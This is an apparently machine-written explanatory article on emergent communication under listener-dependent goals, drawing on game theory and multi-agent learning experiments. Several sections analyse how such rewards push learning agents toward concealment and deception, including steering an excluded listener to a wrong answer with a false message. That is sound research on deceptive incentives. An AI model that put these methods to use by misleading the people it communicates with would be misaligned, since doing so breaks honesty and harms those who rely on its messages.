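# Emergent communication under listener-dependent goals: selective and deceptive messages in multi-agent learning

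## What is a listener-dependent goal?

Emergent communication is a branch of machine learning that studies how artificial agents learn to exchange useful messages by playing games together. A speaker sends a message, and one or more listeners act on it. In most of these games, all players share one score, so the speaker does best when every listener understands. A listener-dependent goal instead raises the speaker's score when one listener succeeds and lowers it when another does. Both listeners may receive the same message.

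### A round of Dixit

In the board game Dixit, players have nearly this kind of goal. Four to six people play with a deck of 84 cards showing surreal illustrations. One player, the storyteller, picks a card from a hand of six, says a word or phrase about it and lays it face down. Each other player adds a card from their hand that might fit the same word or phrase. The storyteller shuffles the cards and turns them up, and everyone else votes for the card they think was the storyteller's.

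*Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* (Kommers, Mihai and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a round of a game that five people played online. A storyteller gives a clue to a card and scores only if some but not all of the other players find it. In this round, the card showed a woman in a long blue cloak, and the clue was "Let it go", a song from the Disney film *Frozen*. Three of the four voters found the card, so the storyteller scored. It is not known why the fourth missed it, but the clue plainly favours people who know the film. To anyone else, it could fit several of the cards on the table. One of the language models in the study offered the clue "A woman in a long blue cloak", which would probably have led all four voters to the card and left the storyteller with no points.

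Kunda and Rabkina (2020), in *Creative Captioning*, proposed Dixit as a grand challenge for AI and wrote the rule down as a formula. With $n$ players, of whom $n_V$ vote for the storyteller's card:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 3 & \text{if } 0 < n_V < n-1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

One example of a good clue is "Monty Hall", for a card that shows a rabbit dressed as a knight standing in front of three doors. Readers who know the probability puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors will identify the card immediately.

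The rest of the scoring matters to a storyteller who cares about the final ranking, because the other players earn points too. Each player who finds the card also earns three points, and every player except the storyteller earns one more for each vote that their own card attracts. In a five-player round that the storyteller wins, the other four therefore collect $4 + 2n_V$ points in total, which is ten if three voters find the card and six if only one does. The storyteller gets three either way. Kunda and Rabkina therefore describe two strategies. A cautious storyteller maximises the probability that the number of finders is in the winning range, while a storyteller who cares about the final ranking tries to be understood by as few people as possible, but at least one.

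The storyteller's goal in Dixit differs from a listener-dependent goal because the storyteller doesn't care *which* players understand. In the experiments in later sections, the researcher decides in advance who should understand, and rewards the speaker for reaching the intended listener and for not reaching the excluded listener.

### Signalling games and referential games

The formal setup of these experiments derives from a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. The world is in one of several states. The speaker observes the state and sends one signal from a fixed set. The listener sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an action. Exactly one action is right for each state, and both players want the listener to choose it.

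The signals have no meaning at the start. The smallest version has two states, two signals and two actions. It is solved perfectly if both players use the first signal for the first state and the second for the second, or if both use the reverse. The game also has stable outcomes in which nobody communicates. If the speaker sends the same signal in every state, the listener can do no better than ignore it, and if the listener ignores every signal, the speaker gains nothing by varying them.

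A referential game is Lewis's game with things to point at. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, built one of the first versions for neural networks that look at photographs. A round goes like this:

1. The program draws two photographs at random and marks one of them as the target.
2. The speaker sees both photographs and knows which is the target.
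3. The speaker sends a single symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100.
4. The listener sees the symbol and the same two photographs in random order, and picks one.
5. If the listener picks the target, both players receive 1. Otherwise both receive 0.

The photographs that the listener chooses between are the candidates, and any candidate other than the target is a distractor. A listener that guesses at random among $k$ candidates is right $1/k$ of the time. This is the chance level, which is one half here. Other designs use more candidates or hide the distractors from the speaker. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018) does the latter, so its speaker has to describe the target without knowing what to distinguish it from. A Dixit storyteller has the same difficulty, since the other players choose their cards only after hearing the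 clue.

After enough rounds the two networks usually settle on a protocol, a mapping from situations to messages and from messages to actions. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) calls such a protocol "emergent" because the symbols start with no meaning or rules of use and acquire both through play. The same survey explains why most researchers insist on discrete symbols. If the agents could exchange vectors of real numbers, error signals could flow back through the channel, and the pair would amount to one large network. A discrete channel keeps the networks separate, so each agent has to treat the other as part of its environment, without access to its internals.

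Some later experiments start with a speaker that already produces English, so its words have meanings from the outset, and a way of using them emerges during training. This design risks language drift, in which a language model trained on task reward alone loses ordinary grammar or starts using ordinary words to mean something else.

### Learning from reward alone

Nobody tells the speaker what the right message would have been. It finds out only whether the round went well. The usual method for learning from so little information is REINFORCE, a rule that dates from 1992. The speaker draws a message at random according to its current probabilities, sees the reward, and makes that message more likely if the reward was good and less likely if it was poor. Rita, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *Language Evolution with Deep Learning*, give the mathematics for communication games. As an update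 to the speaker's weights $\theta$, it reads:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(R - B)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is what the speaker observes, $m$ is the message it sent, and $\pi_\theta(m \mid x)$ is the probability it gave that message. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid x)$ is the direction to move the weights to make the same message more probable. $R$ is the reward and $\eta$ is a small step size. $B$ is a baseline, commonly the average reward over a batch of games, and subtracting it makes the learning less erratic without biasing it.

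Suppose a speaker has ten symbols, gives each a probability of 0.1, and succeeds in half its games, so that $B = 0.5$. It sees a car, happens to send symbol 7, and the listener happens to pick the car. Then $R - B = 0.5$. If the weights were ten scores that a softmax function turns into probabilities, the score of symbol 7 would rise by $0.45\eta$ and each of the other nine would fall by $0.05\eta$. If the listener had picked the wrong photograph, the signs would be reversed. After the success, a listener that trains by the same rule also becomes slightly more likely to pick cars when it receives symbol 7. This lucky success makes another more likely, so a convention can develop.

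The formula contains no term for the listener, and $R$ is just a number, so a researcher can give the speaker different goals by changing only how $R$ is calculated. Rita and colleagues accordingly write separate reward functions for speaker and listener. They also mention a more stable alternative for fully cooperative agents, which is to train both as one network on a shared error signal. Agents with different goals have no shared error signal.

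### Three reward structures

*Know your audience* (Singh, Saxe and colleagues, 2022), the main experiment modelled on Dixit, compares its reward with two older ways of training models on images. Under a classification objective, a model is rewarded for saying something true of the target, such as its class label, whatever the alternatives are. For the card with the blue cloak, "a woman" would do. Under a contrastive objective, as in an ordinary referential game, a model is rewarded for a message that one listener judges to fit the target better than the distractors. "A woman in a long blue cloak" meets that standard if no other card shows one. Neither objective gives a model a reason to say "Let it go", which would require a second listener and a reward when that listener fails to identify the target.

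The table compares the reward structures that recur in this literature. $S$ is 1 if a listener succeeds and 0 if it fails, and $u$ is a payoff that depends on the situation $x$ and the listener's action $a$.

| Structure | Speaker's reward | Listener's reward | What the speaker gains if everyone understands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | $S$ | $S$ | The maximum |
| Partial conflict with a single listener | $u_{\text{speaker}}(x, a)$ | $u_{\text{listener}}(x, a)$ | Depends on how far the two payoffs agree |
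| Listener-dependent reward | $S_{\text{intended}} - S_{\text{excluded}}$ | Its own $S$, for each listener | Nothing |

Bargaining is the standard case of partial conflict. In one game that Lazaridou and Baroni describe, two agents divide a pile of goods that each values differently and privately. One may value peppers highly, for example, while the other has no use for cherries. Both lose if they fail to agree, so they have a reason to communicate, but each also wants the better share. Their messages are cheap talk, meaning that sending them does not itself affect the sender's reward, and that they are neither binding nor verifiable. This doesn't matter when the agents share a reward, because a false message would hurt its sender too, but under partial conflict the listener has reason to discount what it hears.

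Under a listener-dependent reward, the speaker's interests align fully with the intended listener's and conflict fully with the excluded listener's. The difficulty is that the speaker must use one message for both. The reward is $R = 1$ if only the intended listener finds the target, $R = 0$ if both or neither find it, and $R = -1$ if only the excluded listener finds it. The Dixit rule would give the speaker three points in the last case as well as the first.

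A perfectly clear description and complete gibberish both earn the speaker an average reward of zero, so clarity alone doesn't help it. The speaker gains only by exploiting a difference between the listeners. They may know different things, see different parts of the picture, or have different histories with the speaker. If the listeners are identical and hear the same message, they succeed equally often, and the speaker's average reward is zero whatever it says.

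The outcome also depends on whether the listeners can adapt. A frozen listener keeps its parameters fixed while the speaker trains, so the speaker can continue to exploit any weakness it discovers. An adaptive listener keeps learning, and if the speaker is trying to exclude it, it has an incentive to correct that weakness.

### Concealment, selective disclosure and deception

Some ways of failing to inform a listener are more innocent than others. Concealment gives the excluded listener no useful information, so it performs no better than chance, as when parents spell out "i-c-e c-r-e-a-m" in front of a child who cannot read yet. Selective disclosure means choosing which facts to tell each listener without saying anything false, as when a woman tells her sister about her pregnancy in March and her employer in June. Deception benefits the speaker by leading a listener to a false belief or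 a wrong choice, as when someone selling a flat invents a rival bidder.

Dixit can include more than one of these goals. The storyteller mostly conceals, while the other players pick cards that might pass for the storyteller's. Kunda and Rabkina describe a player who votes for one of those cards as "deceived".

The listener-dependent reward does not forbid deception and may encourage it. Suppose a game has four candidates and the intended listener always succeeds. If the speaker conceals the target perfectly, the excluded listener still guesses correctly a quarter of the time, so the average reward is 0.75. To earn more, the speaker has to push the excluded listener *below* chance by steering it towards a distractor. With $k$ candidates, concealment can earn at most $1 - 1/k$, while successful misdirection can earn 1. The difference is 0.5 per round with two candidates but only 0.01 with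 a hundred, so the number of distractors affects how much a speaker can gain by misleading. Formal definitions of deception add conditions about beliefs and intentions that this kind of reward cannot capture.

### How rarely researchers have studied it

Most of what researchers know about emergent communication comes from fully cooperative games, the first row of the table. Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Language*, searched six databases in June 2024 and reviewed 181 papers. Most used fully cooperative games. A few used semi-cooperative games, with individual rewards alongside a common one, and only one paper studied agents that competed with no common goal. The survey classifies whole settings as cooperative, semi-cooperative or competitive, so it has no obvious category for a game in which a speaker cooperates with one listener and competes with another.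 Its counts also describe only this field, because the search used variants of "emergent language" and "emergent communication" and would have missed work on lying or secrecy that goes by other names.

Those habits come from how the field understands itself. Brandizzi (2023), in *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, defines emergent communication as learning to communicate in order to "solve collaborative tasks", although his review also lists negotiation and social deduction games. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) reports a similar gap in the wider field of multi-agent learning, where benchmarks have covered mixed motives less systematically than pure cooperation or pure competition. That paper introduces a platform for mixed-motive games, so the gap helps justify it, but the claim is consistent with the survey's count.

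The neglect is understandable. Peters and colleagues point out that only deceptive language benefits a speaker in a purely competitive game, which makes any language unlikely to emerge. Lazaridou and Baroni similarly argue that listeners lose the incentive to pay attention if speakers' messages serve only the speakers. Both arguments concern speakers whose interests conflict with those of every listener. Under a listener-dependent goal, the intended listener has good reason to keep listening because the messages are meant to help it, and the excluded listener has equally good reason to try to understand them.

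## What does a speaker learn when every listener is meant to understand?

A listener can fail to understand a message even when the speaker gets no reward for excluding that listener. The speaker may have described the target vaguely, or the listener may never have learned the speaker's code. To see what a listener-dependent reward adds, we need to know what speakers learn without it. The usual baselines are the classification, contrastive and reconstruction objectives. Under the reconstruction objective, the listener gets no candidates and has to rebuild the target from the message.

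### Four candidates and three messages

Write $t$ for the target, $m$ for the message and $C$ for the set of candidates. The classification objective is the simplest:

$$R_{\text{class}}(m, t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m \text{ is true of } t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Neither the candidates nor a listener appear in it. The contrastive objective brings in both:

$$R_{\text{con}}(m, t, C) = P_L(t \mid m, C)$$

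In each round, the speaker receives a reward of 1 if listener $L$ picks the target and 0 otherwise. The average reward over many rounds is $P_L$, the probability that $L$ picks the target. *Emergent Natural Language with Communication Games for Improving Image Captioning Capabilities* (2025) uses this reward to train an image-captioning model.

The reconstruction objective comes in two versions, both losses, so lower is better:

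$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = -\log \rho_L(t \mid m) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \lVert \hat{t}_L(m) - t \rVert^2$$

In the first, the listener assigns a probability $\rho_L$ to every object the speaker might have seen. In the second, it makes a single guess $\hat{t}_L$, and the loss is the squared distance between the guess and the target.

A small example, based on the clothing pictures that Singh and colleagues used, shows how the objectives differ. The candidates are a red shoe, a blue shoe, a green shirt and a yellow shirt, and the red shoe is the target. Listener A sees the pictures in colour, while listener B sees them in greyscale and, we assume, can't work out the colours from the shades of grey. Both understand English and guess at random among the candidates that, as far as they can tell, fit the message.

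"Shoe" leaves A and B with two candidates each. "Red" lets A identify the target, but B has to guess among all four candidates. "Red shoe" also lets A identify the target, and it lets B rule out the shirts. For reconstruction, suppose that A knows of eight possible objects, shoes and shirts in four colours, and has to name the right one without seeing any candidates.

| Message | True of the target? | A finds the target | B finds the target | A rebuilds the target | A minus B |
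|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "shoe" | Yes | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| "red" | Yes | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| "red shoe" | Yes | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Under the classification objective, "shoe" is a good answer, although it gives A only a 50% chance of guessing correctly. When A is the listener, the contrastive objective rules out "shoe" but does not favour "red" over "red shoe". Reconstruction favours "red shoe" because it is the fullest description. Only an objective based on the difference between the two listeners favours "red", because adding "shoe" does not help A but doubles B's chance of guessing correctly.

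A false message might earn more than 0.75, which is the reward for "red" and the most a speaker can earn through concealment with four candidates. "Red shirt" would lead B to pick one of the shirts, which is always wrong, while A would still pick the red shoe if it trusts colour over shape. The speaker would then earn 1. The classification objective would give this message no reward, but the contrastive objective would give it the maximum, since its formula doesn't require the message to be true.

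A speaker penalised slightly for each word would prefer "red" to "red shoe" even with only one listener, so this preference alone doesn't show that the speaker is adapting to a second. Singh and colleagues do penalise words, which makes their comparison with a speaker trained for a single listener necessary. That speaker learned to mention both colours and clothing.

### What distractors contribute

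How much does it matter that the speaker takes the distractors into account? Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, ran a comparison that comes close to isolating this. Their agents start with 100 meaningless symbols. For each symbol $w$, the speaker computes how well it fits the target and subtracts how well it fits the best-fitting distractor:

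$$\delta(t, w) = \text{sim}(t, w) - \max_{j \neq t} \text{sim}(j, w)$$

(In training, a smooth approximation replaces the maximum, so every distractor contributes to the update.) If we count matching features in the shoe example, "shoe" scores $1 - 1 = 0$, "red" scores $1 - 0 = 1$ and "red shoe" scores $2 - 1 = 1$, so "red" and "red shoe" tie, as before.

Speakers trained for comparison chose symbols by $\text{sim}(t, w)$ alone, ignoring the distractors, though they were still rewarded for success in the game. With ten photographs of celebrity faces as candidates, success fell from 97% to 38%. With ten everyday scenes, it fell from 97% to just under 10%, which is chance level. With two or three candidates, success stayed above 80%. A symbol that fits the target will often distinguish it from one or two distractors by luck, but rarely from nine distractors.

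The contrastive objective thus rewards a speaker for distinguishing the target from the other candidates. A speaker can do this very well without ever having had a reason to make one listener understand more than another, because only the listener-dependent reward depends on the difference between listeners' results.

### Learning from a listener's mistakes

When a round fails in these games, the speaker usually learns only that it failed. But the listener's wrong choice is evidence of how it understood the message. If a speaker tries to describe the ball by the door and the listener points to the ball by the sofa, the words presumably fit the sofa ball better.

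Tang, Mao and Suhr (2024), in *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication*, put this to use. They placed a speaker and a listener in photorealistic 3D rooms, each with its own view of the same three balls. The speaker saw the target in blue. To the listener all three balls were red, so the speaker had to describe a location. The speaker was LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-and-language model of the time. It described 200 scenes, and people then picked the ball that they thought it meant. The experimenters tried four ways of learning from these picks, and tested each resulting speaker with human listeners on 195 further scenes:

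| What the speaker learns from | Success with human listeners |
|---|---|
| No further training | 59.7% |
| Contrastive update: after a failure, make the description likelier for the ball chosen and less likely for the ball intended | 62.1% |
| Successful rounds only | 65.6% |
| Every round, treating the description as correct for whichever ball the listener chose | 66.0% |
| Pairwise preference: a reward for how much better the description fits the chosen ball than the intended one | 69.2% |

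On the larger test set of 1,375 scenes, the preference method raised success from 58.9% to 69.3%, compared with 67.1% for GPT-4o and 90.6% for human speakers. The average length of the descriptions fell from 61 tokens to 16, almost exactly the human average, although the model saw no human descriptions during this training. In a manual analysis, the share of descriptions that described the ball from the listener's point of view rose from 3% to 21%.

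The experiment shows a speaker moving towards its listener's viewpoint because of that listener's errors. The model went through only one round of training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gains would continue. A speaker with a listener-dependent goal could instead use such errors to keep a listener from understanding, because an excluded listener's wrong picks reveal which descriptions mislead it.

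### Success without shared meaning

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) proved in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* that a protocol that works for reconstruction must group similar things together, so that each message stands for some recognisable kind of object. They also proved that a protocol can work for discrimination, their name for the contrastive game, without grouping things this way.

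The argument concerns protocols with fewer messages than objects, so each message has to cover several. For example, a speaker might have two messages for the numbers 1 to 4, all equally likely. A sensible protocol uses one message for 1 and 2 and the other for 3 and 4, while an odder one pairs 1 with 4 and 2 with 3.

In the discrimination game with one distractor, drawn independently of the target, the distractor shares the target's message half of the time under either protocol, and the listener then has to guess. Both protocols therefore succeed in 75% of rounds, which is the best any protocol with two messages can do. In the reconstruction game, a listener that hears the sensible protocol's message for "1 or 2" guesses 1.5, and its mean squared error is 0.25. Under the strange protocol, the listener's best guess is 2.5 whichever message it hears, and the error is 1.25, the same as with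 no message.

The general result has the same form. If the listener responds to each message as well as possible, the two losses reduce to

$$\text{discrimination: } \sum_m P(m)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{reconstruction: } \sum_m P(m)\,\text{Var}[X \mid m]$$

where $P(m)$ is how often the speaker sends message $m$, and $\text{Var}[X \mid m]$ is how spread out the objects are that share it. (The discrimination formula is for two candidates. With more, it is longer but still depends only on $P(m)$.) The first expression contains nothing about *which* objects share a message. Any protocol that uses its messages equally often is therefore optimal, even one that assigns objects to messages at random.

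Ben Zion and colleagues call a protocol semantically consistent if objects that share a message are on average closer together than objects in general, that is, if the reconstruction expression is smaller than $\text{Var}[X]$. Every optimal reconstruction protocol has this property, provided the speaker can express at least one protocol that has it, but some optimal discrimination protocols lack it.

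The proof uses distance as a stand-in for meaning, but someone might argue that the strange protocol has clear meanings, "outer number" and "inner number". The proof also describes what an optimal protocol *can* look like, not what trained networks do. When Ben Zion and colleagues trained agents on pictures of coloured shapes, with 40 distractors, the discrimination protocols were somewhat consistent. Objects that shared a message varied about 18% less than under a random assignment with groups of the same sizes, compared with 48% less for reconstruction. The discrimination agents were much better at picking out the target, with 62% success against 32%. They also used fewer distinct messages than the reconstruction agents, although the theory favours as many as possible for discrimination. The paper does not resolve this discrepancy.

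Reconstruction has its own weakness, because it never tests a message against a similar alternative. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), a draft, studies language models trained to describe another model's internal states and rebuild them from the description. In its tests, true descriptions outperformed descriptions of other states in all 320 comparisons, but outperformed copies with one false claim in only 60% of 35 cases.

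This also applies to a speaker with two listeners. Its reward is one discrimination score minus another, so the reward by itself does nothing to keep its messages meaningful. But the proof assumes a listener that can learn any reading of any message. A frozen listener that already understands English cannot do that, so to communicate with it, a speaker has to use words roughly as the listener knows them.

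### Codes that fit one partner

Suppose a speaker's messages are clear in principle. Its listener may still misread them. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, showed that the loss in a cooperative game splits exactly into these two problems. For reconstruction with the logarithmic loss, the split is

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{H(X \mid M)}_{\text{information}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_m\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\rho^*(\cdot \mid m) \,\|\, \rho_L(\cdot \mid m)\big)}_{\text{co-adaptation}}$$

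The information term is the uncertainty that remains for a perfect reader, $\rho^*$, who knows the speaker's policy and applies Bayes' rule to it. This term is zero if every message refers to a single object. The co-adaptation term measures how far the actual listener, $\rho_L$, falls short of $\rho^*$.

If a speaker uses "red" equally often for a red shoe and a red shirt, a perfect listener gives each a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 1 bit. A listener that has learned to give the shoe a probability of 0.9 and the shirt 0.1 has an average loss of 1.74 bits. The extra 0.74 bits are co-adaptation loss, which better interpretation by the listener would remove, but only a different protocol would remove the first bit.

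Rita and colleagues measured both terms in a game where each object had six attributes with ten possible values each. The agents trained on 4,000 of the million possible objects. To estimate the information term, the researchers froze the speaker and trained a fresh listener on its messages until it read them as well as possible. The co-adaptation term was the original listener's loss minus the fresh listener's. The information loss soon fell to nearly zero, even on objects the agents had never seen, so the speaker was describing new objects unambiguously. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on the training objects but rose on new ones, which means the original listener couldn't understand the speaker's descriptions of them.

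This overfitting also made the language worse. In one remedy, the experimenters retrained the listener from scratch after every update to the speaker, stopping once its performance on held-out objects stopped improving. A new listener trained on the resulting messages recovered 95% of the attributes of new objects, up from 58% under ordinary joint training. The messages also became more systematic, with topographic similarity, a measure of whether similar objects get similar messages, rising from 0.22 to 0.39. In games with photographs, the remedy again helped agents handle new images, most of all when training images were scarce, but these gains did not go together with higher topographic similarity.

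The split has a consequence for listener-dependent goals, which Rita and colleagues did not study. Imagine that listeners A and B hear the same message and otherwise have the same information, and that the speaker's reward is B's loss minus A's. The information term is identical for both, so it cancels:

$$\mathcal{L}_B - \mathcal{L}_A = D_B - D_A$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the two co-adaptation terms. That is why clarity alone earns the speaker nothing. It can gain only if B misreads the messages more than A does, and if B becomes a perfect reader, the gain disappears. The greyscale listener in the shoe example is in a different position. It lacks information that A has, and no amount of practice with the speaker's messages will let it see which shoe is red.

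### Habits of cooperative speakers

A cooperative speaker does not become concise without added pressure. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (Galke and Raviv, 2024) reviews experiments in which speakers used the full message length available, because longer messages are easier to tell apart and carried no penalty. Human languages give frequent meanings shorter words, and agents did the same only after experimenters penalised long messages and made listeners guess as early as possible. Extra symbols do no harm when every listener is meant to understand, but each one could give a clue to a listener who is not, as "shoe" did for B.

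Systematic structure is similarly unreliable. Galke and Raviv report that it emerges in only some runs, and that periodically resetting the agents' parameters is the most dependable way to encourage it. A reset agent has to relearn the language, which favours languages that are easy to learn.

Success also does not show that two agents understand a signal in the same way. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025), agents took turns as speaker and listener in a signalling game where the speaker never saw what the listener did, only whether both of them earned the reward. The agents always learned to coordinate, but in some pairs the speaker would have responded to its own signal with a different action from the listener's correct one. These pairs had no reason to notice or repair the mismatch. It was exposed when a third agent joined, because agents with mismatched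 interpretations could not coordinate reliably with the newcomer. Groups of three that all played with one another from the start developed shared interpretations.

Toquebiau and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. They measured conventionality, the probability that two agents use the same symbol for the same target in the same scene. In one population of ten, five agents always spoke and five always listened. On photographs with a single distractor they succeeded 98% of the time, but conventionality was under 2% because each speaker had its own language and the listeners had learned all five. When every agent both spoke and listened, conventionality rose to 54%, and when listeners also learned to imitate the speakers they heard, it reached 94%. It stayed above 90% in a population of a thousand. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) tests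 language models for such conventions in games where the same targets come up six times, so that a pair has a chance to settle on names for them.

An outsider may fail to understand a speaker simply because it never learned the code, which can happen even when the speaker was trained only to cooperate with its partner. A fair test of whether a speaker has learned to exclude a listener therefore uses a listener with the same training as the intended one, or gives the outsider time to learn. In Toquebiau and colleagues' experiments, newcomers often needed only time. A newcomer took about 10,000 interactions to understand 95% of messages in populations without imitation, and fewer than 5,000 where imitation had made the language most uniform.

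## When can one public message inform one audience and not another?

The newcomers in Toquebiau and colleagues' experiments could not follow a conversation because they had not yet learned its symbols. Economists have mostly studied listeners who all know the language and what the speaker stands to gain, and who have to decide whether to believe the message. These messages are cheap talk, so only the speaker's incentives can make them credible.

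### How much one listener can believe

Suppose a shop manager tells a fruit supplier how much she needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. The supplier decides how much to deliver and wants to deliver 0.1 more than she needs. If he believed exact figures, she would understate her need by 0.1. He knows this, so exact figures aren't credible.

She can still tell him credibly whether her need is above or below 0.7. If she says "low", he expects a need of 0.35 on average and delivers 0.45. If she says "high", he expects 0.85 and delivers 0.95. When she needs exactly 0.7, either delivery misses by 0.25. She does better by saying "low" when she needs less than that and "high" when she needs more, so she has no reason to lie.

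*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that in the equilibria of a broad class of such games, the speaker divides the scale into intervals and reports only which interval the truth lies in. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected mistakes in the proof, but the theorem stands.

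The intervals become fewer and wider as interests diverge. If both players' losses grow with the square of the error, conditions in *How to talk to multiple audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2011) imply that there can be at most seven intervals when the gap between what the two want is 0.01, three when it is 0.05, and two when it is 0.1. At 0.25 or more, the manager can't convey anything.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 4 Cheap Talk* lists two opposite special cases. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium gives the players the same payoffs as "babbling", in which messages carry no information. When players have common interests, there is an equilibrium that reveals everything. A speaker with a listener-dependent goal faces both cases at once. It could tell the intended listener everything and the excluded listener nothing if it spoke to each privately,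 but both receive the same public message.

### Two states, two audiences

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) presents a minimal model of this situation. The world is in state 1 or state 2, and only the speaker knows which. Listeners A and B start with the same beliefs about how likely each state is. Each then chooses between two actions, and a different action is best for her in each state. Neither listener's payoff depends on what the other does.

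The speaker's payoff is the sum of one part that depends on A's action and another that depends on B's. Let $v_1$ be what the speaker gains in state 1 if A acts rightly instead of wrongly, and $v_2$ the same for state 2. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the corresponding gains from B. A negative value means the speaker prefers that listener to act wrongly in that state.

Will the speaker tell the truth to a listener who would believe either claim? In private with A, a lie replaces the right action with the wrong one, so the speaker is truthful in both states only if

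$$v_1 \ge 0 \quad \text{and} \quad v_2 \ge 0.$$

The condition for B is the same with $w$ in place of $v$. In public, a lie misleads both listeners at once, so only the totals matter:

$$v_1 + w_1 \ge 0 \quad \text{and} \quad v_2 + w_2 \ge 0.$$

If the separate conditions hold, the totals can't be negative, so a speaker who would be honest with each listener in private would also be honest with both in public. The reverse doesn't always hold, because a large gain from one listener can outweigh a loss from the other.

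Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, turned the model into a laboratory game about a coin toss, and their payoffs make good examples. They shifted the numbers so that nobody could lose points, which leaves the incentives unchanged. This is the speaker's side of their game for subversion, the case in which a second listener destroys credibility that the speaker had with the first:

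| The speaker's claim, if both listeners believe it | Points from A | Points from B | Total in public |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| False | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The numbers are the same for heads and tails. In private, A can trust the speaker and B can't. In public, the speaker would gain 5 points by lying, so A can't trust the speaker either.

Mutual discipline is the case in which the speaker can't be credible to either listener alone but can be credible to both together:

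| Coin | The speaker's claim, if both listeners believe it | Points from A | Points from B | Total in public |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Heads | "Heads" | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Heads | "Tails" | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Tails | "Tails" | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Tails | "Heads" | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Whatever the coin shows, the speaker wants A to think it shows tails and B to think it shows heads. Neither listener has reason to believe a private message. In public, a lie would gain the speaker 10 points from one listener and lose 20 from the other, so the speaker does better by telling the truth. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a company that wants its bond-raters to think profits are high and its union to think they are low.

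With two more examples from a later extension of the model, the full set of cases looks like this:

| Case | Credible in private? | Credible in public? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | With both | Yes | Friends deciding where to have dinner |
| No communication | With neither | No | A job applicant describing her own abilities |
| One-sided discipline | With one | Yes | A firm that would mislead a rival but cares more about informing investors |
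| Mutual discipline | With neither | Yes | The company with bond-raters and a union |
| Subversion | With one | No | A reference letter that its subject will read |

In one-sided discipline, the speaker gains credibility with one group by being truthful to another. For example, a firm always wants to discourage a rival from entering its market, so the rival would ignore a private warning. The rival can believe the same statement if the firm also makes it to investors and would lose more by misleading them than it would gain by discouraging the rival. If the rival matters more to the firm than the investors do, the result is subversion.

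The listener-dependent reward from the earlier sections, $S_{\text{intended}} - S_{\text{excluded}}$, lies exactly on the border between these two cases. With two candidates, each $v$ is 1 and each $w$ is −1, so the totals are zero and the speaker is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. If the penalty for informing the excluded listener were slightly larger, no honest public message would be credible. If it were slightly smaller, the speaker would benefit from honesty, and both listeners would learn everything. Neither change produces an equilibrium in which only the intended listener learns.

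### Why break the silence?

Babbling is an equilibrium in all five cases, as it is in Lewis's signalling game. Farrell and Gibbons therefore need an argument for expecting honest talk where it is possible.

If everyone expects babbling and both listeners would take their first action if they heard nothing, a speaker in state 2 could surprise them by saying that the state is 2 and that it would have no reason to say so in state 1. The listeners can check this reasoning against the payoffs, so it would be odd for them to keep ignoring the speaker. The argument requires a language rich enough to express this reasoning and listeners who can follow it, and learning agents that start with meaningless symbols and conflicting interests have neither.

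The argument also fails if the speaker prefers silence. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who will promote one of two employees and wants to keep both. Suppose each employee gains 3 from staying if she gets the promotion, 1 from leaving if she doesn't, and nothing otherwise. An honest announcement would make the one passed over leave. Without an announcement, both believe the odds are even, so staying is worth 1.5 on average and leaving 0.5. Both therefore stay, as each would if she knew the promotion were hers.

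### What people did in the laboratory

Battaglini and Makarov recruited 48 Princeton students, who played 18 rounds in pairs and then 20 rounds in groups of three, with new partners and randomly assigned roles each time. The speaker saw the result of a coin toss and sent "heads" or "tails". In the groups of three, the speaker had to send both listeners the same message. Everyone could see all the payoffs, and 25 points were worth a dollar.

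Each public game was the sum of two of the private ones, so the experimenters could measure the effect of adding a second listener. They counted how often the message was true and how often each listener chose the action that would be best if the message were true. If the theory is right, both rates should be 100% in games where honesty is an equilibrium and about 50% in games where babbling is the only equilibrium, because a meaningless message matches the coin half the time.

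| Public game | Prediction for all three | Speaker told the truth | A acted on the message | B acted on the message |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full communication | 100% | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| One-sided discipline | 100% | 92% | 97% | 17% |
| Mutual discipline | 100% | 94% | 95% | 92% |
| Subversion | 50% | 80% | 22% | 69% |
| No communication | 50% | 56% | 55% | 70% |

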